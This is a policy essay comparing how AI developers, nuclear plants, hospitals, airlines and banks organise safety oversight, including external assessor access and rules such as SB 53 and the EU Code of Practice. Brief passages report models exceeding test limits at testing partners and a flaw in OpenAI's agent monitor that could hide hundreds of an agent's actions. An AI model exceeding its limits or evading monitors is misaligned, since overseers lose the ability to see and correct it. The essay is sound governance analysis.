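| What the company can withhold | Customer data, legally privileged material, model architecture | Anything it finds infeasible or risky to share, or that is its intellectual property | Whatever it hasn't approved |
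| Publication | No veto; METR can publicly contest redactions | Two reports; OpenAI can redact secrets but not findings merely because they are unfavourable | Nothing public about models used only internally |

Apollo has a team of six for four months, and Transluce has six weeks, with a longer visit planned for early 2027. Apollo can't publish what it learns from conversations with employees unless OpenAI confirms it or Apollo can establish it some other way. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo is allowed to say so, which is useful because readers will at least know where to be suspicious.

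Critics think this falls far short of Altman's promise. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, pointed out in an NPR report reposted by HeadTopics that no assessor can read the company's internal Slack messages and that only two of the four seem able to talk to employees. She said interviews show assessors what they have missed. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) objects that in many cases OpenAI approves the assessors and picks the staff they may speak to. The magazine's parent organisation is suing OpenAI, but the article's description of the terms largely matches what the assessors published. Korbak said the company had overpromised in September and now wanted to "quietly walk back" its promise.

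OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded assessments exist yet and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time. It said assessors can ask to speak to employees who aren't on the approved list, and can request official statements about things they learned informally. This is a fair answer for a first attempt, and no law required OpenAI to allow the assessment. But it doesn't explain why Anthropic could offer METR so much more a month earlier.

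Anthropic's arrangement also has a gap. It keeps model architecture off limits, and the dispute about Astra was over architecture. METR could still measure how much of a model's reasoning appears in its chain of thought, but it couldn't examine a planned design and warn that the next model's reasoning would be harder to read.

Giving outside assessors more access also creates problems. Three outside researchers spent six days at OpenAI investigating the Hugging Face attack, and there was so much material that they had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents. One of them, Ryan Greenblatt, said the agents' work was often wrong or overconfident. Outside testing can also cause incidents. OpenAI (2026) reported in August that models had gone beyond the limits of the test at two testing partners. METR's *Updates* mentions that attackers stole one of the group's access keys to public models this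 year, although METR believes they got nothing sensitive. A developer that opens its systems to ten assessors has ten more places from which secrets could leak, so its caution is at least partly justified.

### Whether outside checks can replace a common structure

If outsiders could reliably measure how well each developer controls its models, the structure of its safety teams would matter little. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) is a small step in that direction. METR assessed the risk from AI agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI in a single exercise, although the four companies organise their safety staff differently. It also stated that, except where noted, no company had redacted anything important to the report's conclusions. A regulator with results like these could compare developers directly and let each decide where to place its testers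 within the company.

But an assessor can't stop a release or a training run. In the summer of 2026, a METR researcher and one from Redwood Research, another nonprofit, spent three weeks looking for weaknesses in the system OpenAI uses to monitor its agents. They found several, including one that could have hidden hundreds of an agent's actions. OpenAI received a 61-page report and said it had fixed the problems that affected its working safeguards. The researchers hadn't verified the fixes, according to Reuters' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*. The quality of the fixes, and any decision to delay a training run to make them, depended on people inside the company.

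Outside checks also depend on insiders for information. Korbak was OpenAI's technical contact for the evaluators who investigated the Hugging Face attack. An assessor who doesn't know which of 10,000 logs to open needs help from someone like him, and that person needs to know they won't be fired for answering. Protection for staff therefore becomes more important, not less, when a developer brings in outside assessors.

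The assessors at OpenAI look at training, monitoring and alignment tests, but, as thezvi points out, none of them is tasked with checking whether the company follows its own safety practices. An assessor doing this would ask whether the Safety Advisory Group saw the tester's result, what it advised and why the leadership disagreed. Transluce may come closer to this in 2027, when OpenAI plans to show it how test results inform release decisions. Until then, only OpenAI can answer those questions, and without an internal auditor it may not know the answers.

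Good outside checks would make it less important for every developer to have the same reporting lines, but more important for each to have a few things that an assessor can rely on: a named person who decides on releases, a record of what that person knew, staff who may speak freely, and a board that gets the full report. Companies as different as Microsoft and Magic could supply all of these without reorganising, but they would have to send the assessor's finding to someone other than the manager whose launch it would delay.

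## What happened when nuclear plants were told to set up safety units

In September 1980 the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) told newly licensed nuclear plants to set up a new kind of safety unit. Five engineers would work full time at each plant but report to someone elsewhere in the company who wasn't responsible for producing power. This design might also appeal to an AI regulator because it puts safety staff close enough to see the work and makes them independent enough to criticise it. Two years later, researchers visited 13 plants. Managers at some plants ignored nearly everything the engineers recommended, while managers at others with almost the same unit acted on the advice promptly.

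### Five engineers who could only advise

The rule followed the accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania, where a reactor partly melted down in March 1979. The operators there hadn't learned from an earlier warning at another plant, Davis-Besse. *The Organization and Management of Nuclear Power Plants* (Carroll and Cebon, 1990) quotes Herman Dieckamp, president of the company that owned Three Mile Island, as saying that this failure to pass on experience had "significantly contributed" to making the plant vulnerable. Reports of unsafe events at US plants had also risen from about 90 in 1970 to more than 3,000 a year by the end of the decade, and somebody had to work out which ones mattered.

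The NRC's *Independent Safety Engineering Group (ISEG)* (1982), the specification for one plant, has the engineers study the plant's own operation, reports of events and industry advice, and check independently that staff do their work correctly. They make detailed recommendations to a manager but don't sign off on anything. The NRC had therefore decided where the unit sat, whom it reported to and how it was staffed, and had given it no stop authority.

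Marcus (1988) estimated in *Implementing Externally Induced Innovations* that a safety unit could cost a plant more than half a million dollars a year. He couldn't find out why the NRC had chosen five engineers.

### Thirteen plants in two groups

Marcus, a management researcher at the University of Minnesota, and a team of analysts compared the official specifications of 24 plants with the NRC's standard text. The sample was all six plants licensed since the accident and 18 others chosen at random. In 1982 the team visited 13 of the 24, usually for three days, and held 80 interviews with safety review staff. The visits were useful because many of the documents turned out to be incomplete or inaccurate.

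The team called a plant "rule-bound" if it did what the NRC's text said and little more, and "autonomous" if it went its own way. At least three people sorted the plants independently, and NRC officials and plant staff then checked the result. Since only newly licensed plants had to have the unit, each label covers several kinds of behaviour:

| | Licensed after the accident (unit required) | Licensed before it (unit not required) |
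|---|---|---|
| Rule-bound | Set up the unit exactly as prescribed (2 plants) | Added a subcommittee or one full-time reviewer (3) |
| Autonomous | Began creating a safety department under a vice president (2), or added the five engineers to the quality assurance staff (2) | Planned a different system and hired some of the staff (2), or set up a similar unit voluntarily (2) |

In 1982 the rule-bound plants reported an average of 34.0 unsafe events due to human error, such as a failure to follow a procedure. The autonomous plants averaged 11.1, even though they generated a slightly larger share of the power they were capable of (61.7%, against 59.1% at the rule-bound plants). But the most serious events, those involving major deficiencies in safety systems, averaged 3.5 at autonomous plants and 4.4 at rule-bound ones, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

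Marcus concluded that plants are safer when their managers can adapt a regulator's demands. He added that regulators should be wary of companies that strictly obey a rule, because they may not achieve its purpose.

### The same unit, ignored and followed

The most useful evidence in the study comes from four plants. Two had followed the NRC's instructions exactly, and two had set up nearly the same unit before the NRC required it. All four had five on-site engineers who reported to someone in the corporate office, so an inspector who checked only the structure would have passed them all.

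Where the plants had obeyed, the engineers worked in a temporary building in the car park and needed visitors' badges to enter the plant. Staff said the unit's role was unclear and the unit didn't fit in with the way the plant worked. One plant manager pointed to a huge stack of its recommendations and held his thumb and forefinger a quarter of an inch apart to show how few the plant had acted on.

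At the plants that had acted early, people described engineers who had years of operating experience, knew what was possible and could judge whether a problem was significant. Managers there accepted the engineers' recommendations and carried them out promptly.

The evidence of failure is stronger than the evidence of success. A manager who admits that he ignores his safety engineers has little reason to make it up, but the praise at the other two plants came from safety review managers, who may well have wanted their own units to look good.

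Marcus thinks the difference arose because people resist what an outsider imposes on them and accept what they have chosen. The engineers' experience could also explain it. The industry was short of skilled people, and a new plant that had to find five engineers quickly may have hired whoever was available. In that case, some of their advice may not have been worth following. The number of recommendations was probably a problem in itself, since a manager who receives hundreds can't easily pick out the few that matter. Carroll and Cebon argue that well-run plants limit the information people have to deal with so that they can notice the important signals.

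An AI developer could comply with a similar law and gain very little. It could hire five testers, have them report to the general counsel, and give them a finished model but no access to the training records or the researchers. To check whether such a unit worked, a board could ask what share of its recommendations managers had accepted in the past year and how long they took to reply. A high acceptance rate could mislead, though, because a unit can achieve one by recommending only easy changes.

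### Whether obedience caused the accidents

The contrast between 34.0 and 11.1 seems to show that literal obedience makes a plant less safe. But the rule-bound plants were already doing worse. Marcus (1988), in *Responses to Externally Induced Innovation*, a companion paper on the same 13 plants, gives the average number of reported events of all kinds over three years:

| | 1981 | 1982 | 1983 |
|---|---|---|---|
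| Rule-bound plants | 92.6 | 109.2 | 98.6 |
| Autonomous plants | 49.4 | 45.3 | 56.0 |
| Gap | 43.2 | 63.9 | 42.6 |

Marcus treats 1981 as the year before the new arrangements took effect. The gap between the groups of plants grew by almost half in 1982, as his theory predicts, but returned to its 1981 level in 1983. After he adjusted for each plant's events in 1981, the difference was statistically significant in 1982 but not in 1983. If the plants' responses had made a lasting difference, the gap should have stayed wide as the new arrangements became established.

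The most striking result, on human errors, has no "before" figure, because the NRC changed its definition of these errors between 1981 and 1982. Subtracting them from the 1982 totals leaves about 75 events at the average rule-bound plant and 34 at the average autonomous one. This large gap in events not blamed on human error suggests that the plants differed in much more than their response to one rule. For example, the autonomous plants belonged to more profitable companies, and good management could explain their higher profits, fewer events and greater initiative.

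Marcus tried to rule out such explanations with regressions, but 13 plants are too few to do that. His fullest model uses six factors, about one for every two plants. With so little data, a model can fit nearly perfectly and still predict poorly for other plants.

The evidence that a bad record leads to obedience has a similar weakness. Marcus used a probit model, which estimates the chance of one of two outcomes, to test how a plant's chance of responding autonomously depended on its number of events in 1981. The model sorted 11 of the 13 plants correctly, but guessing "autonomous" every time would have got eight right. The estimated effect was 1.52 times its standard error, below the 1.96 researchers usually want.

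Because the team held its interviews between February and September 1982 and measured safety over the same year, an interviewer who heard about a plant's bad year might have judged its response more harshly. Some of the autonomous arrangements were also too new to have prevented many errors in 1982. Two plants had only a plan and some of the staff, and two more were still creating their new departments.

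The biggest problem with using the study as evidence against common structures is how it labels the plants. Only two of the five rule-bound plants had the prescribed unit, and the other three weren't required to set one up. The autonomous group includes two plants that chose almost exactly the structure the NRC wanted and two that had planned for changes nobody required. The comparison is therefore partly between plants that did the minimum and plants that did more, and managers who volunteer for extra safety work probably run safer plants anyway. Of the six plants that had to comply, four did so in their own way. This is how a common minimum requirement should work, and the study gives no reason to think those four plants would have been safer without it.

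The event counts also depend on what each plant chose to report. Carroll and Cebon object to using event reports as a measure of management, because the reports result from other things as well as management.

Marcus compared eight large plants with the same type of reactor from the same manufacturer, four in each group. The rule-bound plants averaged 112 events in 1982 and the others 48.5, so differences in technology probably don't explain the gap. But he doesn't give the 1981 figures for these eight, which would show whether the gap already existed. He also acknowledges that his interpretation "does not establish causality".

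### Weak plants get the least freedom

Plants with bad records tended to follow the NRC's text literally, though data from 13 plants can't prove why. The gap of 43 events in 1981 is so large that it is unlikely to be due to sampling chance.

Marcus explains it as a vicious circle, which would mean that the plants that most need a new safety rule benefit from it least. The NRC is less willing to grant exceptions to a plant that has had many unsafe events. The plant's managers may also feel safest doing exactly what the rule says, because then nobody can blame them. They set up a unit they don't believe in, the plant learns little from it, and its record stays bad. A plant with a good record has more freedom and uses it to set up a unit its staff accept.

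He suggests that weak plants would probably improve with more freedom. His data provide little evidence for this, because only one of the eight autonomous plants had a 1981 record typical of the rule-bound group. A regulator could reasonably fear that a badly run plant would use its freedom to do less. In the simple model of developers that lean towards weak oversight, this is the case where a common rule works better than free choice.

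Other evidence is less favourable to autonomy. Marcus himself cites studies by Paul Nutt, who found that planned changes succeeded most often when senior managers justified the change and helped to design it, rather than leaving it to the people below them. Carroll and Cebon describe Maine Yankee, then a plant with an excellent reputation, which met the regulators' needs immediately so that inspectors wouldn't have to keep coming back or go looking for problems. So ready compliance isn't always a sign of bad faith, though the plant's reputation is weak evidence that it was safe.

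An AI regulator might still want to give more freedom to developers with good records. But if those records consist of self-reported incidents, a developer can earn more freedom by reporting less. The vicious circle would then affect honest developers as well as weak ones. It would be safer to base that freedom on outside assessors' findings, or on how quickly a developer fixes the problems it reports.

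### Two plants with opposite designs

People can follow strict rules without becoming helpless. In 1992 and 1993, the French sociologist Mathilde Bourrier studied two American nuclear plants that had the same regulator but organised their maintenance in nearly opposite ways. In *Organizing Maintenance Work At Two American Nuclear Power Plants* (Bourrier, 1996), she calls them A1 and A2 and considers both highly reliable.

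She watched them during scheduled outages, when a plant stops generating power so that crews can refuel, test and repair it. The crews have hundreds of jobs to finish quickly, but some cooling must keep running throughout, so they can't touch equipment until the operators allow it. They must also follow written procedures word for word, although no procedure covers everything they find when they open a pump.

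| | A1 | A2 |
|---|---|---|
| Settling conflicts between operators and maintenance crews | A planning centre of almost 100 people stands between them | The two groups negotiate directly, with a planning service of 37 |
| Changing a procedure that doesn't work | Only engineers may change it, and they sit in the foremen's offices during outages | The foreman and crew rewrite it, and a committee of senior managers approves changes that affect safety |
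| Preparing for an outage | Eighteen months of detailed work, with the plan frozen four months before the start | An overall plan by a small team, then longer shifts |
| Checking finished work | Usually outside contractors, who also advise the crews | Technicians from the plant, who volunteer for a week at a time |

A1 discourages initiative. Its managers reject even good ideas during an outage, because a change might upset compromises that took months to reach. This works because these engineers are always close by to help. A1 has as many of them as foremen, so a crew stuck on a bad procedure usually gets a new one quickly. Bourrier thinks that without this support A1's rigid system could put the whole outage at risk. The arrangement also suits A1's union, which doesn't want its members to do work outside their defined jobs.

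A2 gives its crews much more power, and senior managers are available at almost any time to check how the crews use it. The committee meets every morning, or sooner if necessary. If approval took days, crews might work around the procedure to keep to the schedule, as workers did at a French plant that Bourrier studied earlier.

She found a third arrangement at that French plant. Managers never openly acknowledged their workers' skill, but they left gaps in the procedures, and workers filled them to show their competence and keep some independence. Different groups had little in common and often competed. Yet according to Bourrier, the plant was productive and had an impressive safety record.

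These cases suggest that the parts of a structure depend on one another. A company that copied A1's ban on changing procedures but didn't hire the engineers would leave its crews stuck, and one that copied A2's freedom without the morning committee would have nobody checking the changes. Carroll and Cebon similarly warn that the best practices from several successful plants may not work well together. A regulator who took an executive risk officer from one AI developer, a safety council from another and embedded testers from a third could end up with a structure that no successful company has ever used. Carroll and Cebon also describe a utility with a fire protection officer at each plant, plus a fire protection engineer, a programme manager and a matrix manager at the company level. With so many people responsible, it wasn't clear who was in charge.

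The quality checks at both plants go against the usual advice that inspectors should be independent. A1's contractors help crews with difficult steps and then inspect the result, so they may overlook their own mistakes, but their help is a large part of why crews accept them. At A2 a technician inspects the work of colleagues he will rejoin the following week. During his week as an inspector, though, he reports to the head of quality control instead of his foreman. The technicians told Bourrier that nobody could hide bad work from them, because they knew the plant too well.

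An AI developer could try something similar by lending research engineers to the safety team for one model review and having the head of safety assess their work during that time. The engineers would know where to look for problems but, like A2's technicians, they would soon rejoin the people they had assessed.

Bourrier doesn't compare the plants' accident records, so one of them may have been considerably safer than the other. Her case that both were reliable rests on observation and interviews, and workers who like their system will tend to say that it works. She does show that two plants under the same rules could organise the same work very differently and both keep running, which anyone who claims that only A1's design is safe has to explain.

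### Compliance on paper in hospitals

A hospital can adopt a checklist and then ignore it, much as a nuclear plant can set up a safety unit that its managers ignore. Alingh, van Wijngaarden and colleagues (2018), in *The influence of environmental conditions on safety management in hospitals*, interviewed 48 managers and safety staff at five Dutch hospitals. They distinguish two ways of managing safety. In control-based management, managers set procedures, monitor whether staff follow them and tell staff how well they comply. In commitment-based management, managers try to make staff care about safety and take responsibility for it.

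Hospitals tended to favour control when inspectors, accreditors or insurers made detailed demands and could punish hospitals that didn't meet them. For example, the Dutch inspectorate can close a department, so a hospital that fears this has little room to experiment. After a good inspection, staff felt they had more freedom. The pattern resembles Marcus's circle in a different country and industry, though Alingh and colleagues didn't measure whether the hospitals with less freedom became less safe.

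All five hospitals sometimes complied only on paper. A board member at one of them admitted that, faced with yet another evaluation framework, staff had started ticking boxes instead of thinking about the risks. A nurse manager at another said that everything was in order for an accreditation visit, but that it "collapses into a heap again" once the visitors had left.

But the hospitals also accepted many rules imposed by outsiders, particularly when staff thought the rules dealt with a real danger. One doctor defended the compulsory pause before surgery, when the team checks what it is about to do, because it addressed a weakness. A nurse manager at the same hospital refused to write a checklist for inserting a certain kind of catheter because her department had gone years without the type of infection it was meant to prevent. Support from respected doctors and close inspection also helped.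 These findings count against the simplest reading of Marcus, that people resist a rule because it comes from outside.

The commitment approach can also fail, because people who are free to set their priorities may put safety second. At one hospital in financial trouble, a board member said the board spent 90% of its time talking about money. Alingh and colleagues therefore recommend balancing the two approaches. The hospital with the best published safety scores doesn't fit neatly into either approach. Its staff chose to adopt rules stricter than the official ones after discovering that their patients had a higher risk of a certain infection than patients at other hospitals.

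If AI developers behave like these hospitals, an inspector who announces a visit will find a tidy safety framework, a named risk officer and minutes of every meeting. She would learn more by choosing a release from four months earlier that nobody expected her to examine and asking the testers what happened to their objections.

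## What the rules prescribe: functions or structure

The safety units of 1980 departed from the usual US approach to regulating nuclear companies. Ten years earlier, the NRC's predecessor had adopted a quality assurance rule, still in force, that let each company decide its own structure. Aviation law prescribes a single post, while the standards for the largest US banks come close to prescribing an organisation chart. Most AI rules leave structure largely to the developer. The main American exception is the White House accord of September 2026, which no court can enforce.

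### Nuclear power: free structure, with conditions

The Code of Federal Regulations' *Quality Assurance Criteria for Nuclear Power Plants and Fuel Reprocessing Plants* apply to the parts of a plant that prevent or limit accidents. A company must put in writing who has authority over work on these parts. The people who check that work must report to a level of management high enough to give them "sufficient independence from cost and schedule when opposed to safety considerations". They must also be free to identify problems, propose solutions and verify that the solutions were carried out. As long as they have this independence and freedom, the organisational structure "may take various forms", because companies differ in their size, work and locations.

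NASA's policy before the Columbia accident was similar, and the shuttle programme's managers decided what counted as independent. The nuclear rule is harder to evade because it also requires independence for particular tasks. Someone other than the designer must verify a design, although both may work for the same organisation. Inspectors can't inspect their own work, and auditors can't audit an area they are directly responsible for. An AI developer could follow the same rules without creating a new department by having someone who didn't build a safeguard test it.

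The company must also keep records that name the inspector, give the result and describe any action taken on deficiencies. It may set hold points, where work stops until its designated representative agrees to continue. This is a written form of stop authority, though the company has some say over where the hold points go.

Companies have to describe their management controls when they apply for an operating licence, so the regulator can examine the controls before a plant starts up and compare them with the records afterwards. AI developers don't need a licence to train or release a model, so a law with the same wording would be much weaker for them because nobody would have to approve their controls first.

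The rule was still in force in August 2026, but plants may soon have an alternative. In July the NRC proposed a second, optional set of criteria, according to Nuclear News' *A closer look at the NRC’s reactor licensing revamp* (2026). These would focus more on performance and vary the requirements with a part's importance to safety. They would also end NRC oversight of some suppliers, which is worrying given the Tacoma metallurgist who falsified tests on submarine steel for three decades. The proposal is part of a revision that President Trump ordered in May 2025, with final rules due from the NRC within 18 months.

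### Aviation: one accountable executive

US airlines must have a safety management system, a formal process for finding hazards, controlling them and checking that the controls work. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Safety Management Systems* requires each company to name an "accountable executive" who has final authority over operations, controls the money and staff for those operations, and is ultimately responsible for safety.

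Aviation law makes the accountable executive responsible for safety, although this person has the strongest reason to keep the aircraft flying. The role is almost the opposite of an independent risk officer's, but the executive can't blame a small safety budget on somebody else. In guidance for its inspectors, the FAA (2026) explains that companies must integrate the safety system into their existing business structure rather than build a separate safety organisation.

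This gives some support to Mark Chen's argument for bringing safety closer to research at OpenAI. But companies must also decide which levels of management may accept a risk, and give employees a confidential way to report hazards without fear of reprisal. Manufacturers that hold both the design and production certificates for a product must send the FAA a summary of these reports every six months, so the regulator can learn about a problem even if the accountable executive would prefer to ignore it.

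The rest of the system depends on the company's size and complexity. The accountable executive must appoint "sufficient" managers to run it, but the rule gives no number. Operators with a single pilot who does all the safety work are exempt from 13 provisions, including the requirement for a confidential reporting system, since the same person would file and receive the reports.

The FAA, but not the public, can ask a company for all the information that shows it complies. Airlines have had to meet the current version of the rule since May 2025. Charter companies, air tour operators and existing manufacturers have until 28 May 2027, so it is too early to judge the rule by its effect on a company like Boeing.

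### Banking: close to a fixed structure

The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, has set out minimum standards for banks with at least $50 billion in assets. The OCC expects three separate units: the front line, independent risk management and internal audit. This is the three lines model with most of the details filled in:

- The chief risk executive is one level below the chief executive and has unrestricted access to the board.
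- The board or its risk committee approves that person's appointment, removal and pay.
- No executive from a front line unit oversees independent risk management.
- Internal audit has a head with similar protections.

If an AI regulator copied these standards, OpenAI would probably have to undo its July merger. A front line unit is, among other things, one that works to generate revenue, and a research division that builds the company's main product would surely count. The head of safety could then no longer report to a vice president of research.

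Under a less conspicuous clause that may be more useful, risk managers should tell the board when their view of a material risk differs significantly from the chief executive's. Most proposals for AI developers give safety staff a right to approach directors, but using that right takes courage. A duty to report disagreements makes this easier, because staff can tell their boss they had no choice.

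Banks still have some freedom. They may have several chief risk executives, and an outside firm can do the annual assessment of the whole arrangement. The standards are also formally guidelines, not regulations, but a bank that ignores them can face informal action and eventually a public enforcement order, according to the law firm Sullivan & Cromwell.

In a proposal in the Federal Register (2025), the OCC criticised the "extreme prescriptiveness" of its own standards and suggested raising the threshold from $50 billion to $700 billion, which would cut the number of banks covered from 38 to eight. The other 30 could design arrangements around their own business and risks. The OCC expects this to save staff time, leave directors freer to oversee strategy and encourage better ways of managing risk. It also asked whether to withdraw the standards altogether. The threshold in the published text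 was still $50 billion in late August 2026.

US bank supervisors are also paying less attention to procedure. Mondaq's *OCC And FDIC Finalize Standards For Unsafe Or Unsound Practices And MRAs* (2026) describes a joint rule, effective from 2 November, that focuses enforcement on material financial risk rather than on faults in policies, processes or documentation alone.

The OCC's change of mind deserves some weight, because it has supervised banks under these standards since 2014. But bank supervisors who stop examining structure can still examine capital, bad loans and cash. An AI regulator has no comparable measures and would have to rely on test results, whose reliability depends on the independence and resources of the people who ran the tests. The OCC's argument therefore doesn't justify ignoring structure at AI developers, although it is a good reason to keep the list of requirements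 short.

### Europe's code has a structure inside it

The European Union's AI Act has imposed duties on developers of general-purpose models since August 2025. A year later, the Commission gained the power to fine them up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Developers can show that they comply by following the Code of Practice or by other means. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft signed the Code, xAI signed only its chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused to sign.

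Signatories must give enough staff, money, information and computing power to the people who hold the code's four responsibilities for severe risks. A tester who needs another week of computing time before a launch could cite this requirement, which is more useful to her than a job title.

The code lets each company distribute the responsibilities as it sees fit, but it also offers a shortcut. A signatory gets automatic credit if it does the following:

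- A board committee or an independent council oversees risk management.
- The executives who run research and products own the risks.
- A different executive, such as a chief risk officer, supports and monitors them, and doesn't also run research or products.
- An internal audit function, or something equivalent, provides assurance.

This is the three lines model again, offered as the easy way to comply. Companies may choose another arrangement, but they then have to explain to the regulator why it is adequate, so many will probably adopt the model. A rule about functions can therefore lead companies to the same structure even though it doesn't require one.

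OpenAI may not qualify for the shortcut. If it gave the monitoring job to Mia Glaese, she holds it alongside a senior research post, a combination the code excludes. Anthropic would have the same problem if it relied on Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer. Either company may have given the job to another executive or convinced the Commission that its own arrangement works. Outsiders can't tell, because signatories send their full frameworks to the Commission's AI Office and publish at most a summary.

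In a smaller company, one board member can take the place of the oversight committee, and the board can periodically review risk management itself instead of relying on an internal audit function. But even a small company needs an executive who supports and monitors the work.

### The American rules

California's SB 53 has been in force since 1 January 2026. Its heaviest duties fall on developers that have trained a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations and have annual revenue above $500 million. They must publish a safety framework that covers, among other things, their "internal governance practices", but the law lets each company decide what those practices are. It also requires an anonymous channel for safety staff to report dangers, with regular updates to officers and directors.

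The company must then follow the framework it has published, and the state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation. Detailed promises therefore carry a legal risk that vague ones mostly avoid. A developer that writes "the head of safety reports to the chief executive" must keep that arrangement or publish the change and its reasons within 30 days. If it writes "senior leaders oversee safety" instead, it can reorganise as often as it likes without amending the framework.

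New York's RAISE Act, which starts on 1 January 2027, follows California's law closely but adds a shorter, 72-hour deadline for reporting serious incidents, higher fines for repeated violations and a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services. That department already supervises banks, so it has experience of asking who is responsible for what. Illinois has its own measure, SB 315. Where it falls on the same scale depends on whether it names a post, restricts who may hold that post or requires an outside audit.

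The White House accord calls for an internal checking team and a board committee, which is more structure than California's law requires. The accord is voluntary, so a company that never sets up the committee would break its commitment without breaking the law.

A signatory could bind itself to the accord's four layers by copying them into its California framework, which it would have to follow. Checking whether the companies do this is an easy way to judge how seriously they took the signing ceremony.

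| Rule | What a developer must have | What it may choose | How an outsider could check | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU Code of Practice | Someone for each of four responsibilities, with adequate resources | Who holds them, and whether to use the shortcut | The AI Office can demand documents; the public sees summaries at most | Voluntary, but the AI Act behind it is in force, with fines since August 2026 |
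| California's SB 53 | A published framework that covers governance, and an anonymous reporting channel | Posts, reporting lines and committees | Anyone can read the framework; only the state can enforce it | In force since January 2026 |
| New York's RAISE Act | Much the same, with faster incident reports | Much the same | Anyone can read the framework; a state office oversees developers | Starts in January 2027 |
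| White House accord | Controls, an internal checking team, an external auditor and a board committee | The auditor, testing methods and where the team sits | Only through what companies and auditors publish | Signed in September 2026; unenforceable |

None of these AI rules clearly gives safety staff the power to stop a release. The European code comes closest, since signatories promise not to go ahead if the risks are unacceptable, but the company's leaders can still make that judgement. The nuclear industry's hold points have no equivalent in AI law.

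### Comparing companies and noticing changes

The best argument for also requiring a common structure is that outsiders currently can't compare developers. Most of what the public knows about OpenAI's reorganisations came from leaked memos and former employees, and no public document established whether its Preparedness team still existed. If all developers had the same structure, an inspector would easily notice a missing team.

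An organisation chart can be misleading, as the title of risk officer was at many banks before the 2008 crisis. An AI developer could likewise keep its chief risk officer while cutting its testing budget in half.

Regulators could get most of the benefit by standardising what companies disclose. British banks already have to keep a "responsibilities map" showing who is responsible for what and who reports to whom, and regulators get a new version when it changes significantly. If AI developers had to publish something similar, OpenAI could still have put its safety teams under research in July, but it would have had to disclose the move and the new reporting lines. Companies would also find it harder to reorganise quietly just before a difficult launch.

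Such a map would embarrass some developers and might help competitors recruit their staff, but these drawbacks are small. A list of managers and committees doesn't show how to train a model, and companies could leave out the names of junior employees.

### What it costs a small developer

Suppose a common structure requires a risk officer, a head of internal audit and a few staff for each, at a total cost of $5 million a year. That is 0.05% of the budget of a developer that spends $10 billion a year, but 10% for one that spends $50 million. The smaller developer might otherwise have used the money to pay for most of its testing, so the requirement could reduce the amount of safety work it does.

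Rules could exempt small companies, as aviation rules and the European code partly do, but it is hard to decide what counts as small. The number of employees is a good guide to how much structure a company needs, but not to how dangerous its models are. California uses revenue as well as computing power, so a start-up that uses investors' money to train a very capable model can avoid the duty to publish a framework until its revenue reaches the threshold. Some duties, such as reporting serious incidents, still apply.

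The OCC's approach is better on this point because the agency sets a threshold by size but can also apply the standards to a smaller bank whose operations are highly complex or unusually risky. An AI regulator could do the same for a small developer with a dangerous model. It would have to use this power sparingly, or small companies couldn't plan for it.

Cost is therefore a good argument against requiring every developer to adopt a full organisation chart, but a weak one against requiring a few functions. A company of 30 people can name someone who decides on releases, keep a record of objections and hire an outsider to judge the finished model. A company that can't afford to do this probably can't release a frontier model safely.

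### Copying the form

In 1977 the sociologists John Meyer and Brian Rowan argued that organisations often adopt structures because other people regard them as proper, then keep them separate from daily work. A company gains legitimacy from having a safety department whether or not anyone listens to it. The engineers in the car park at two nuclear plants and the hospital staff who ticked boxes fit this description.

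Detailed rules may distract bank supervisors as well as the companies they inspect. At a congressional hearing on the bank failures of 2023, Jeremy Newell testified that supervisors had come to focus overwhelmingly on processes and governance structures rather than on the financial risks these were supposed to control. The OCC quotes him in support of its proposal.

However, developers already copy one another's safety frameworks without a law requiring it, and the accord may encourage six companies to announce similar committees within a few months. The risk of empty structures is therefore a reason to write rules about powers that are hard to fake, not to leave everything to the companies. For example, a bank's board approves the risk officer's pay, a nuclear inspector's record shows what happened to each deficiency, and an airline's accountable executive controls the safety budget. An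 AI regulator could borrow any of these without adopting the rest of that industry's organisation chart.

Companies can fake these too, but it takes more effort. A board can approve whatever pay the chief executive suggests. Convincing false records require several people to agree to lie, and one of them may use the anonymous reporting channel.

### When everyone has the same flaw

A common structure also means that a mistake in the design affects every company. Before the 2008 crisis, many banks estimated risk from past experience in similar ways, so they missed the same danger. If every AI developer put its final safety judgement in a separate department that sees only the finished model, none would notice a problem that shows up only during training.

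This argument is less decisive than it sounds. In an invented example with five developers, any given structure has a 10% chance of containing a hidden flaw that would let a dangerous model through.

| | Five different structures | One shared structure |
|---|---|---|
| Average number of developers with a flaw | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Chance that at least one has a flaw | 41% | 10% |
| Chance that all five have a flaw | 0.001% | 10% |

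If the five companies organise their safety teams differently, they are very unlikely to all fail together, but it is much more likely that at least one will fail. Which matters more depends on the danger. If a flaw in one company's model leads to a wave of fraud, variety helps because customers can switch to a sound alternative. But a shared structure looks safer when a single release could cause a catastrophe, since the other four companies being sound would not prevent it.

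The comparison assumes that the shared structure is as good as the average company's own. Regulators might choose a better one, because they could learn from every developer's incidents, or a worse one, because there is little evidence about which structures work for AI.

The comparison also leaves out how companies learn from each other. When companies organise their safety teams differently, one that catches a problem shows the others what they are missing, whereas a flaw they all share may stay hidden until it causes an accident. With a shared structure, one correction can then fix every company, which is an advantage if the correction comes quickly. But while a company can change its own procedures in a week, a structure written into law may stay in place for years after its flaws are known.
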